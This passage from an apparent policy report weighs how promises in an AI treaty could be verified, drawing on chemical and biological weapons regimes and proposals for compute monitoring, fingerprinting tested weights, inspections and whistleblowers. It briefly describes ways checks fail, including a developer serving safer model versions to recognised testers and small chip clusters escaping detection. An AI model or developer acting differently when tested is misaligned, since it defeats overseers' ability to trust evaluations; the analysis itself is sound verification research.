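Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because many of the ingredients also have civilian uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories as well as weapons stores, and tracks the chemicals needed to make weapons. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Declarations were again the weak point. Syria joined in 2013, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

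The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no verification system. A laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of a pathogen from a tiny sample, with equipment that vaccine makers also use. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets.

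In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification as one of seven topics (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). The group's ninth session, in August 2026, ended with a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures must also cover threats that AI makes possible.

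Misuse of AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones because the dangerous item is small, easy to copy and hard to tell apart from legitimate work. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though they couldn't check compliance, and some broke it in secret. An AI agreement could work better if it regulated something that outsiders can see.

### Which promises fit the available checks

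Baker and colleagues designed their system for large training runs, which take thousands of chips for months. An attack takes far less computing power. Eighteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can run a compressed copy of Kimi K3. That is about 1/500 of the number of chips that satellites can reliably detect. The strictest of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor any group of more than 16 such chips. In principle that would include the attacker's machines, but nobody knows how to find every group of that size.

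| Promise | What others could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run | Chips, electricity and work at known data centres | Hidden sites, and methods that need fewer chips |
| No release without testing | Whether a published model is the one that passed the tests | Abilities the tests overlook, and weights handed over privately |
| No attack on hospitals | Evidence from victims afterwards | Preparations, and attackers whom nobody can identify |
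| Prompt reporting of incidents | Whether reports match company records and the accounts of staff and victims | Incidents that nobody noticed or that insiders kept quiet |

The methods are best suited to checking a promise not to carry out large training runs, but this promise would do the least to curb misuse in the near future. It would not remove the capable models that people have already downloaded. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that if governments control only computing power, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. A company could also distil a rival's model instead of training one from scratch.

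**No release without testing.** This promise matters much more for criminal misuse, and part of it is easy to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compliance with safety tests among the things that can be verified now or soon. Before a release, the developer could give both governments a digital fingerprint of the weights that passed the tests. Anyone could then compute the fingerprint of the published file and compare the two. If they didn't match, the developer would have released an untested model. The rival could also download the model and repeat the tests, which would make it risky to report false results.

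Checking whether a rival has published a model doesn't require inspecting its data centres, because anyone can see the publication. Published weights can't be recalled, so the check works by making developers expect a penalty. It can't show whether the tests were adequate, or stop a government from secretly giving the weights to a friendly hacking group and claiming they were stolen.

Hosted models are somewhat harder to check. A rival can open an account and test the safeguards, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a safer version of the model.

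**No attack on hospitals.** Checks are weakest for this promise. Cankaya's system is meant to detect banned uses of permitted models, such as ransom attacks or help with biological weapons, which Cankaya considers the hardest kind of violation to catch. The system could work in a commercial data centre whose owner had agreed to inspections. But an intelligence service would be very unlikely to let a rival examine random samples of its work, and could run its attacks from a few machines elsewhere. Other governments would mostly have to wait for an attack and then try to prove who was behind it.

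Whistleblowers are particularly useful for checking a promise to report incidents promptly, since employees know when their company found out about an incident. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, staff could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and would meet inspectors regularly. If the company claimed it had discovered a break-in on Friday, an engineer who had discussed the break-in three weeks earlier could tell the inspectors.

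Biology needs a different rule, because a small amount of data may be enough to teach a model something dangerous. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, as a ban on dangerous pathogen data would have to. Testing the finished model for knowledge of dangerous pathogens would be a useful second check, although it would depend on evaluators asking the right questions.

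Premise 5, that states can find measures that are worth keeping and can be checked, is therefore sound for tests before release and partly sound for incident reports. Testing and reporting could both start before anyone builds a neutral data centre or a new chip. For limits on large training runs, the premise depends on equipment that developers have yet to build and on inspections that neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted. It fails for most promises about what intelligence services do with their own models, so a treaty that included them would have to rely on the fear of retaliation.
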